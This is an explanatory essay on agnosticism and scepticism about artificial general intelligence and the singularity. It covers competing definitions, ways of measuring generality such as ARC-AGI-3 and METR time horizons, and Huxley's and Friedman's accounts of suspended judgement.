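# Agnosticism and scepticism about artificial general intelligence and the singularity

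## What AGI and the singularity are, and the claims made about them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across the whole range of cognitive tasks, including learning new ones. The singularity is the radical break in human affairs that some writers expect once AI systems start building better AI systems. Several large companies are trying to build AGI. Many people doubt that they will succeed, or that a singularity would follow if they did. Sceptics about either claim think it is false or very improbable, while agnostics withhold judgement because they think the evidence does not settle the matter.

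Agnosticism and scepticism both have to be about some definite claim. But "AGI" and "singularity" each have several meanings, and people often treat largely unrelated predictions as one.

### What counts as AGI

The oldest definition in *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, comes from a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology and international security. It covered systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. In jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun credits Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg with popularising the term in 2002. Goertzel wanted a title for a book, and a name that would distinguish the work from "narrow" AI, meaning programs such as backgammon players that could do only the one thing they were trained for.

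Definitions have multiplied since, largely because they are meant to measure different things. Some measure cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten domains drawn from the psychology of mental testing, including reasoning, memory and perception. The paper warns that it defines human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that a high score would not directly predict automation.

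Other definitions are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR also lists purely financial definitions, such as a system that generates $100 billion in profits or one that brings world economic growth to 10%. The profit figure reportedly comes from a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its main early investor. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the agreement would have kept Microsoft from benefiting from any AGI that OpenAI built, so a good deal of money depended on the definition.

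The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. A program that plays chess very well after millions of practice games but cannot learn draughts would rate poorly by this definition, despite its performance at chess.

Two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several definitions to test the strong claim that present systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 established the claim only under the definitions based on task performance. It did not do so under the psychometric and skill-learning definitions, and the economic ones were inconclusive without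 evidence that the systems were replacing labour. One person chose and scored the definitions, and nobody has yet repeated the exercise independently. Newer systems may also change particular results, but the definitions would still measure different things, and better evidence about the systems cannot by itself make them agree.

Another difficulty is deciding which human the machine has to match. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes surveys and forecasts that use quite different benchmarks. "High-level machine intelligence" can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, while "top-human-expert-dominating AI" equals or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The two could arrive years apart. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people vary so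 much in education, culture and access to tools. Even meeting a fixed human standard, it argues, would not make a machine general, since human competence is itself an adaptation to a narrow range of problems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects several popular definitions for much the same reason.

This seems to be an objection to the word "general" more than to the idea. A system that could do all the cognitive work people can do, and learn what they can learn, would matter enormously even if there were problems that neither it nor people could solve. The working definition given at the start therefore requires only the human range of abilities. It covers that whole range, including learning, so it is more demanding than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work". Someone might reasonably expect AGI in OpenAI's sense fairly soon but doubt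 the fuller version.

### The word "singularity"

The idea of runaway technical progress is older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and that he later predicted progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

The use of "singularity" for technological change goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, but only at second hand. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir written after von Neumann's death, Stanislaw Ulam (1958), a friend of twenty-five years, recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam reports this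 in one sentence, in his own words, and doesn't mention thinking machines. He brings it up while discussing von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science.

The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence "explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that such a machine would exist before 2000. Two current terms reflect his idea. A superintelligence is an AI system far more able than any human in nearly every cognitive domain. Some authors set a higher bar; *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares superintelligence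 with large organisations of people. An intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, defines it as the change that follows when technology creates intelligence greater than ours, a point past which our existing models of the world stop working. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He knew Ulam's sentence and noticed that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without it there would merely be a glut of technical riches. He did not require that intelligence to be artificial. Besides computers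 that "wake up", he listed large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who wrote a 2005 book on the singularity, returns the emphasis to acceleration. He argues that any single technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off, but a faster-growing one takes over, so the succession as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He extends this pattern back to the early universe and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge. This merger is what he means by the singularity, and it differs greatly from Good's single machine and even more from a remark about the pace of modern life.

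After several years of collecting and editing accounts of the singularity, Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* that every careful one combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as computing power or economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point beyond which we cannot foresee events, which Eden compares to the horizon of a black hole. The definition is useful mainly for showing where people disagree. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but denies that its arrival would matter more than earlier steps in the growth of complex systems. Eden's claim to cover every careful account is more doubtful, because he treats von Neumann's phrase as canonical, yet Ulam's report of it does not mention superintelligence.

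"Singularity" also has a stricter mathematical sense, in which a quantity goes to infinity at a finite time. If a quantity x grows in proportion to itself, so that dx/dt = kx, it grows exponentially. It becomes very large but is finite at every date, so Kurzweil's exponential has no singularity in this sense. If the growth rate itself rises in proportion to x, so that dx/dt = kx², the growth is hyperbolic. The solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which goes to infinity at t = 1/(kx₀). If x starts out growing at 10% a year, that happens after ten years. Genewein and colleagues point out that, of the two, only hyperbolic growth produces a mathematical singularity, though people now use the word for any rapid take-off. They add that in finite systems friction usually bends the curve into an S well before the date of the singularity.

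In current debates about AI, "the singularity" usually means something close to what Good and Vinge described, a radical break in human affairs that an intelligence explosion would supposedly cause. Writers do not always distinguish the explosion from the break. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, use both names for one chain of events that starts with human-level AI. The distinction matters because someone could accept that AI systems will speed up AI research and still expect the process to stall before it radically changed human affairs.

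### Four claims, and what follows from what

With the terms in place, four claims come apart:

- Automation: AI will automate many particular cognitive tasks.
- Possibility: AGI is possible.
- Timing: someone will build AGI within a stated time, say by 2040.
- Singularity: AGI will lead to a singularity.

The automation claim implies none of the others. To automate a task is to have a machine do work that people did, whatever else the machine can do. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes systems with limited powers of learning and reasoning that "excel at the automation of particular tasks" from the project of creating a generally intelligent agent. Such systems could automate a thousand tasks without any of them being able to learn another. Success at automation may still be evidence that AGI is on its way, but how good that evidence is remains an open question,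 and a person can accept the automation claim without inferring that AGI is coming.

Economic definitions of AGI blur the difference between predicting AGI and predicting widespread automation, which is one reason people miss it. If AGI just means autonomous systems that outperform humans at most paid work, then enough automation comes close to being AGI, and the two claims differ only in degree, whereas on the fuller definition they differ in kind. A prediction about when AGI will arrive also doesn't strictly imply widespread automation, since a company might build AGI by 2040 but cost or law might keep it out of most workplaces.

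The claim that AGI will arrive by a certain date implies that AGI is possible, but AGI might be possible and still never arrive, because the money runs out, governments forbid it, or nobody finds the method. Each date and each definition also gives a different timing claim. Aguilera Briones cites older survey figures for two milestones that sound almost alike. The median expert date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while full automation of labour did not reach even odds until 2116, 69 years later.

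Credences make such positions easier to compare. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks AGI is exactly as likely as not to arrive by 2040 has a credence of 0.5 that it will.

If one claim implies another, nobody can coherently be more confident in the first than in the second. Confidence that AGI will exist by 2035 therefore cannot exceed confidence that it will exist by 2050, and neither can exceed confidence that AGI is possible. These credences can still differ widely. Someone can coherently have a credence of 0.95 that AGI is possible and 0.05 that it will exist by 2035, and that person is sceptical only about the date.

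The singularity claim, as people usually mean it, assumes that AGI is possible and that someone will eventually build it, though not by any particular date. A weaker, conditional version is only that if anyone builds AGI, a singularity will follow. Even a person who thinks AGI is impossible could accept that. The probability that AGI arrives by 2040 and leads to a singularity is the probability that it arrives by then multiplied by the probability that a singularity follows if it does. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, the result is 0.1. Two people can both reach 0.1 while disagreeing about which factor is smaller, so an argument that changes one person's estimate may not change the other's.

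All of this assumes the modern sense of "singularity". A proof that AGI is impossible would not rule out a singularity in two other senses. If a singularity is only accelerating technical change, which is roughly what Ulam reported, it does not require AGI, since ever faster progress in energy, medicine and transport might qualify. Vinge's version requires superhuman intelligence, but this could come from improved human brains.

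People nonetheless tend to sort one another into believers and sceptics. Fisher and Severini do somewhat better. They separate "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, from sceptics, then divide the transformationalists into those who think the outcome inevitable and those who think it merely likely, with a similar split among the sceptics. Jasmine Sun, whose history of the term came up earlier, is still hard to place. She counts job loss and the augmentation of human workers among the effects of automation already under way, and expects them to grow "whether or not AGI has been formally declared". She appears to take the possibility of AGI for granted, since she describes it as "already arriving" in "fits and starts", but writes that "nobody knows when we'll get there, or where 'there' is". "FOOM", slang for a sudden intelligence explosion, "currently seems improbable" to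 her because AI research also needs collaboration, time and physical resources, though she holds this view only weakly. Sun writes that she would not call herself a believer yet, but she does not fit well with the sceptics either, since the same essay complains about people who regard language models as buggy auto-complete.

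## Automating tasks and building a general intelligence

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as reading an X-ray or translating a contract. A job is the bundle of tasks that one worker does. A radiologist reads scans, but she also advises on which scans a patient needs, discusses the results with surgeons and trains junior colleagues, so a machine that reads scans automates only one of her tasks. As the economist Daniel Susskind recounts in *Technological Unemployment* (2021), a paper by Autor, Levy and Murnane brought this distinction to economists' wider attention in 2003. Earlier models had treated technology as making workers more productive at everything they did. Thinking about tasks let economists describe a machine that helps a worker with some tasks and displaces her from others.

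Generality is the range of different tasks that a system can do or learn to do. Counting tasks is not enough to measure it, because people can divide work as finely or as coarsely as they like. Playing chess and running a hospital can each count as one task. Chess has fixed rules and a small board, but running a hospital well requires the ability to do hundreds of other things, some of which nobody could list in advance. A machine that could run a hospital well would have to be very general, even if that were its only task.

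### Three ways to measure generality

One approach is to ask how many tasks a system does and how well. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) set out a grid for this in *Position: Levels of AGI*. Its rows are levels of performance. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, a "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one does better than everyone. The percentiles cover only people who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. The two columns are "narrow", for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills.

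AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, appears on the grid as superhuman but narrow. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays competently but did most other things less well, so they appear as general but only "Emerging". A system's rating depends on its minimum performance over most tasks, so a few brilliant results don't raise it.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but below 100%. Aguilera Briones adds that the choice of tests and any later revision of the levels still depend on the laboratory that wrote the levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the grid allows only two degrees of breadth. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) replaces these with graded levels of generality, based on how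 many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied they are.

François Chollet's measure, described earlier, is how efficiently a system learns new skills. Very roughly, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines this as skill gained divided by the sum of priors (what the system's makers built in) and experience, averaged over a range of tasks, with more credit for tasks further from anything the system has met before. Two programs might reach the same standard at a new card game, one after twenty hands and the other after twenty million. The DeepMind grid would rate their play equally, but Chollet's measure would give them very different scores. He measures efficiency because a developer with unlimited data can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but hardly generalises at all.

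This measure is hard to apply, because nobody knows quite how to count the relevant experience of a language model that has read a large part of the internet. It also leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, since a very efficient learner that had not yet learned anything would score well. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

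The third approach tests separate mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, uses ten from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
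| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, such as the name of someone the user had introduced the day before. Developers usually compensate by giving a model a huge working memory or letting it search documents. Hendrycks and his co-authors call these workarounds "capability contortions", which cover for the missing ability without supplying it. The scores date from October 2025 and later systems would do better on some abilities, but the individual scores are still more informative than the total. Hendrycks and his colleagues say that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory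 would suffer from a form of amnesia.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability equal weight because high scores for speed can then make up for having no memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also proposes an alternative to the plain average. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's single zero would reduce its result from 57% to 0%. Neither figure seems right as a summary of what GPT-5 could do, which is a good reason to avoid a single number.

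Researchers at Google DeepMind have since moved towards profiles too. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties and propose comparing systems on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The list includes some faculties that Hendrycks's does not treat separately, such as attention and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). They argue that a system that lags behind people on any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They have not scored any system this way, and they found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

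### What success at a task proves

When a machine does something remarkable, people often conclude that general intelligence must be that much closer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", borrowing the phrase from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The mistake is to assume that a single path leads from the earliest programs to full intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey did get closer to the moon, but better climbing could never take it there.

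The first fallacy that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Her examples include Deep Blue, a chess computer hailed as the first step of an AI revolution, and GPT-3, a language model described as a step toward general intelligence.

Skill at one task is a fairly good sign of general ability in people, but not necessarily in machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a general factor called *g*. It's therefore reasonable to guess that a chess grandmaster could learn accountancy. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that the debate about general intelligence in machines has largely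 ignored the research on human testing, where the phrase already had a definition.

Success at a task can still be evidence that AGI is near. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the success would be if AGI were near than if it were not. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 that AGI is near, or odds of 1 to 4. If the success is equally likely either way, the odds should not change. If it is twice as likely when AGI is near, the odds become 2 to 4 and the credence rises to a third. Before 1997, a person who thought only a general intelligence could play championship chess should have expected a machine's victory to be very strong evidence that AGI was near. But Deep Blue's design showed that a narrow method was enough, so its victory was evidence against that belief about chess but little evidence about AGI.

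GPT-3 is a harder example for Mitchell. Its developers trained one network to predict text, and it turned out to do many tasks that nobody had programmed separately. Its successors do many more. Mitchell notes that the unexpected obstacle for AI has always been common sense, yet Hendrycks and his co-authors gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for it, though on easy questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Language models' progress is better evidence about AGI than Deep Blue's was, because the range of tasks they can do has been growing, and range is what distinguishes general from narrow systems. But it would be the first-step fallacy again to assume that this range must keep growing until it covers everything people can do.

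### What the lack of general intelligence proves

The opposite mistake is to argue that a particular task is safe from machines because they lack general intelligence. This argument assumes that a machine can match an expert only by copying the way the expert thinks. Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and the law, and his son Daniel named this assumption the "AI fallacy" in *The Future of the Professions* (2015). Someone who accepts it will reason that diagnosis takes judgement, that machines have no judgement, and that this part of a doctor's work is therefore safe from them.

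Chess is the standard counterexample. Strong human players recognise patterns, form plans and look closely at a few promising moves. Deep Blue, which examined about two hundred million positions a second, won with no general intelligence and hardly any of what people would call insight. Twenty years later AlphaZero, which still counts as narrow on the DeepMind grid, learned by playing against itself and beat the best existing chess program over a hundred games without losing one.

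Economists made a similar mistake. Autor, Levy and Murnane held that machines could do "routine" tasks, whose rules a person can spell out, but would struggle with tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, which people cannot put into words. Susskind points out that this described the expert systems of the 1980s, for which programmers had to write down every rule. Later systems found patterns in data instead, and could at least partly do many supposedly non-routine tasks. His main example is a Stanford system that learned from 129,450 past cases to tell from a photograph whether a freckle was cancerous, and did so as well as twenty-one dermatologists. Doctors may already use some of the patterns it found without being able to explain them, while others may be new.

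Critics also suspected that the system was partly detecting rulers, since some of the photographs included one and doctors are more likely to measure a mark that worries them. Susskind replies that the system still appeared to outperform doctors on photographs it had not seen. But such errors are a real drawback of unfamiliar methods, because a dermatologist would not be misled by a ruler, and a hospital may not discover the error until it uses the system on different photographs. Susskind accepts that machines have not fully automated diagnosis or driving, and that self-driving cars still needed human attention when he wrote.

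The AI fallacy also doesn't show that narrow machines can do everything. For a task as broad as running a hospital, the lack of general intelligence may be an excellent reason to think that no machine will manage it soon. But this reasoning holds only if no narrower method would work, and people have often been too confident of that.

### A general intelligence made of narrow parts

Suppose separate AI systems could together do every cognitive task. One translates, another drafts contracts, another designs circuits, and a program sends each request to the right system. It isn't obvious whether the collection is an AGI.

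Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could take roughly this form, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Each service produces a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time, and needs no aims beyond producing that result. Drexler expected developers to automate more and more of their own work, until the collection included a service that developed new services. The collection could then exceed human ability in every field without anyone building a single generally intelligent agent.

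This service for developing services lets the collection do more than its makers prepared it to do. If a government introduces a new tax that none of the existing services can deal with, the collection as a whole can learn to deal with it, even if no single service in it can. Without the service for developing services, people would have to build another service to handle the tax.

Morris and colleagues would then have little reason to deny that it is general, since they judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it. Their grid has a cell for general systems that are not AI, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks online. No single worker there has to be able to do every task. Burnell and colleagues likewise favour testing whole systems, partly because the human brain also consists of modules with different functions.

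The answer is less clear by Chollet's standard. If a new service needs thousands of examples and a month of development to acquire a skill that a person would learn in an afternoon, the collection can do many tasks but learns inefficiently. Combining services is a further problem. Negotiating a company merger involves law, finance and a sense of what the other side will accept. Someone or something has to divide the work and notice when the legal advice undermines the financial plan. If people do this, the AI systems alone are not general. If a program does it well for any problem, much of the generality is in that program, and the collection looks less like a set of narrow services than Drexler suggests.

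A collection of services would count as AGI on the working definition used here if it could create new services quickly and coordinate them without human help, because it could then do and learn whatever people can. A fixed collection would not qualify, however many services it had. Recent systems combine the single-model and collection designs, since companies train one broad model and then connect it to tools, instructions and sometimes other AI systems.

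### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, raises a similar question about where a system ends. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games, and a system's score depends on how efficiently it solves them compared with people. About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline, which for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

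ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes back its moves and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still use. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses the record when a conversation gets too long. Under the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort the testers set. With the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7%.

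OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher score, but its objection has some force, because a human player remembers what she was thinking a moment ago.

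ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare companies fairly, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on that harness, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. On the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerated an already large jump because the two scores came from different harnesses.

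The 99.9% figure seems the better guide to what Astra can do. Burnell and colleagues warn that testing a whole system credits the model with abilities that come from its surroundings, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. But keeping track of one's own reasoning is much more a part of thinking than using a calculator is. Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines.

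However, ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The action count is only a partial measure of that efficiency, because it leaves out everything the model learned in training before it saw the games. The test is much further from covering "any skill", since the games are deterministic, with a narrow format and closed-ended goals. ARC Prize said when it launched them that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. A system that fails at something people can typically do is not an AGI, but passing one test leaves every other skill untested. According to TNW, Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", a weaker claim than saying that Astra isn't AGI.

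ARC Prize now plans harder tests, including some for open-ended innovation, and a reader might suspect that it will always find another one to set. Morris and colleagues offer a sensible limit, arguing that once a system has passed a large and varied set of tests, including new ones that the testers keep adding, any remaining failures will be too specialised to matter in practice. Passing a single family of puzzle games falls far short of that standard.

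### What a long time horizon means

People also read METR's time horizon as a measure of general intelligence. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They took tasks mostly from software engineering, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, timed skilled people on them, and recorded how often each AI system succeeded. For each system, they fitted a curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the human time and found where it crossed 50%. The best model of early 2025 had a time horizon of about fifty minutes, and later models have much longer ones.

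A system with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours, though the system itself may finish in minutes. It won't necessarily be reliable on shorter tasks. If we assume for simplicity that it is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each unit of human-equivalent work, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. With h at ten hours, the system would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about three hours, and 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes. People often do better than this model predicts, which *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes to their ability to learn during a task, have insights and, through metacognition, notice and recover from their own errors.

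A system that can do longer tasks can't necessarily do a wider range of them. A long programming task may draw on the same few skills at every step, while a good nurse may need only seconds to see that a patient is hiding pain. Kwa and colleagues chose tasks that people could time and that computers could mostly score automatically, so the tasks tend to be self-contained and have clear goals. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface were dozens of times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though it thought poor tools might partly explain the gap. Newer systems will have different gaps, but the result shows why a horizon measured on software can't represent the whole range of human work.

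A long horizon is still better evidence of generality than a high score on short questions. To finish a project that would take a person days, a system usually has to plan, keep track of what it has done and fix its mistakes, which are abilities that are also useful outside software. To find out how far they carry over to other kinds of work, researchers have to test systems on that work.

### A difference of kind or degree?

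There is a good case that general intelligence differs from task automation only in degree. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) starts from Chollet's definition and reasons that a more intelligent agent can acquire a wider range of skills, so general intelligence is a scale rather than a yes-or-no property. Recent systems seem to be moving along this scale. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on seven of Hendrycks's ten abilities and worse on none, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% on one harness. Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024), both cited in *A Definition of AGI*, found that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used in training. If abilities rise together as developers train larger systems, those systems share something general that they can have more or less of. Human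 generality has limits too, since no individual performs consistently at every task, yet we still call people generally intelligent.

The best argument for a difference of kind is that having many skills does not amount to being able to acquire new ones. A company could write separate programs for a million tasks and still have none that could do the next new task. Writing a program for that task would not help with the one after it. Hendrycks's results support the same view, since the total score rose from 27 to 57 with no improvement in long-term memory, which was still missing. *Cognitive Dark Matter* traces the uneven performance of AI systems to particular missing capacities, including metacognition, and argues that how these systems fail matters as well as how often. If that is right, systems might keep improving at individual tasks and still lack what they need to be general.

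Both arguments seem correct, but they concern different abilities. The ability to learn new tasks differs in kind from the ability to do certain tasks, however many. Yet the ability to learn also comes in degrees, since systems differ in how many kinds of thing they can learn, how much practice they need and how long they keep what they have learned. Astra has a good deal of this ability, at least for small games. One more task that developers automated with a purpose-built system or a mass of examples is therefore weak evidence that AGI is getting closer. Success at varied tasks that a system had no chance to practise is much stronger evidence, especially if the system can still do them a month later.

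## What separates an agnostic from a sceptic

According to Ferrari and Incurvati (2021), the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley introduced the word "agnostic" in 1869 in a speech to the Metaphysical Society, a club whose members debated religion and philosophy. In *Agnosticism* (1889), Huxley recalled that most of his fellow members were "-ists of one sort or another", quite sure that they had attained "gnosis", or knowledge, and had more or less solved the problem of existence. Since he was quite sure he had not, he named himself in contrast to the gnostics of Church history, who claimed to know a great deal about things he was ignorant of.

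Huxley called agnosticism "not a creed, but a method": following reason as far as it goes, and not pretending that a conclusion is certain when nobody has demonstrated it or could. The method applies to much more than religion. Earlier generations had been confident that Romulus and Remus existed, but Huxley remarked that most of his contemporaries had become agnostics about them. He also expected agnostics to change their minds, since later discoveries might prove what nobody could yet prove.

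Henry Wace, the Principal of King's College, thought an agnostic was an infidel who preferred a politer name. A believer in AGI might similarly say that agnostics about it are sceptics who prefer a politer name. Huxley replied to Wace that failing to find good evidence for a claim is different from calling it false. He pointed out that nobody would accuse him of disbelieving the Duke of Wellington if he doubted that the Duke had said "Up, Guards, and at 'em!" at Waterloo.

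But Huxley rejected some claims that he couldn't disprove. He discusses the Gospel story in which demons leave a man and enter a herd of pigs. He admitted that he had no objection in principle, since parasitic worms pass between people and pigs and, for all he could prove, spirits might too. Truthful people he respected believed equally improbable stories about spirits. Yet he wrote that he "utterly" disbelieved in unclean spirits, because everything he knew about medicine and the history of superstition counted against them, and because he thought that the more improbable testimony was, the more corroboration it needed. He was thus a sceptic about demons, though he was an agnostic about the problem of existence. Similarly, someone who can't prove that AGI will never arrive may still be a sceptic about it.

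A sceptic who calls AGI very improbable but not impossible follows Huxley's rule against false certainty as well as an agnostic does, so the rule alone doesn't separate the two. To tell them apart, we need to know what withholding judgement involves.

### What it takes to suspend judgement

The philosopher Jane Friedman argues in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) that being agnostic about a claim takes more than neither believing nor disbelieving it. Cavemen neither believed nor disbelieved that the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgement about it.

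A person can consider a question, form no belief about it, and still not be agnostic. Friedman asks her readers whether her mother sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One reader sees that he has no idea and suspends judgement. Another starts to think it through, but the plumber arrives and he forgets about it. Neither has a belief, but only the first, who finished thinking, is agnostic. Resisting belief isn't enough either. Someone who is terrified of spiders may refuse to believe anything about their eyesight because she can't bear to think about them, not because she is taking a position on how well they see.

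Friedman argues that suspended judgement is an attitude, like belief, and that it consists in or expresses a person's indecision about whether something is true. On this view, the agnostic about God has an opinion, "a (roughly) neutral one". Friedman rejects the definition of an agnostic as someone who lacks a belief for good reasons, such as a lack of evidence. The counterexample is a man who is agnostic about Martians because there is no way to find out whether they exist. When NASA announces a test that can find out, but has no results yet, he loses his reason for having no belief, but he doesn't stop being agnostic at that moment.

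Philosophers disagree about what kind of attitude agnosticism is. On Friedman's account, as Ferrari and Incurvati describe it, agnosticism is an attitude that can't be defined as a lack of belief or disbelief. *Suspending is believing* (2021) objects that if suspending judgement is wholly distinct from belief, it is hard to explain how evidence can make it more or less rational, and proposes a theory based on belief instead. Avnur (2020), in *What is Wrong with Agnostic Belief?*, says that an agnostic should hold that the evidence doesn't sufficiently indicate either answer. The dispute doesn't matter much for AGI, because on all these accounts an agnostic has taken a position, and she could be wrong to take it if the evidence is better than she thinks.

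Many people with no view about AGI are not agnostics. Some have never heard of it. Others have read a headline and thought about it briefly, or avoid the subject because it frightens them. A survey with a "don't know" option will group all of them with people who have studied the arguments and found them inconclusive.

Friedman also excludes people who think there is no fact of the matter. If Rick is a borderline case of "tall", someone may refuse to say either that he is tall or that he isn't, but she has not suspended judgement, because she doesn't think there is anything to find out. Similarly, some people think "AGI" has so many meanings that "AGI will exist by 2040" is neither true nor false. They can become agnostics or sceptics only after choosing a definition.

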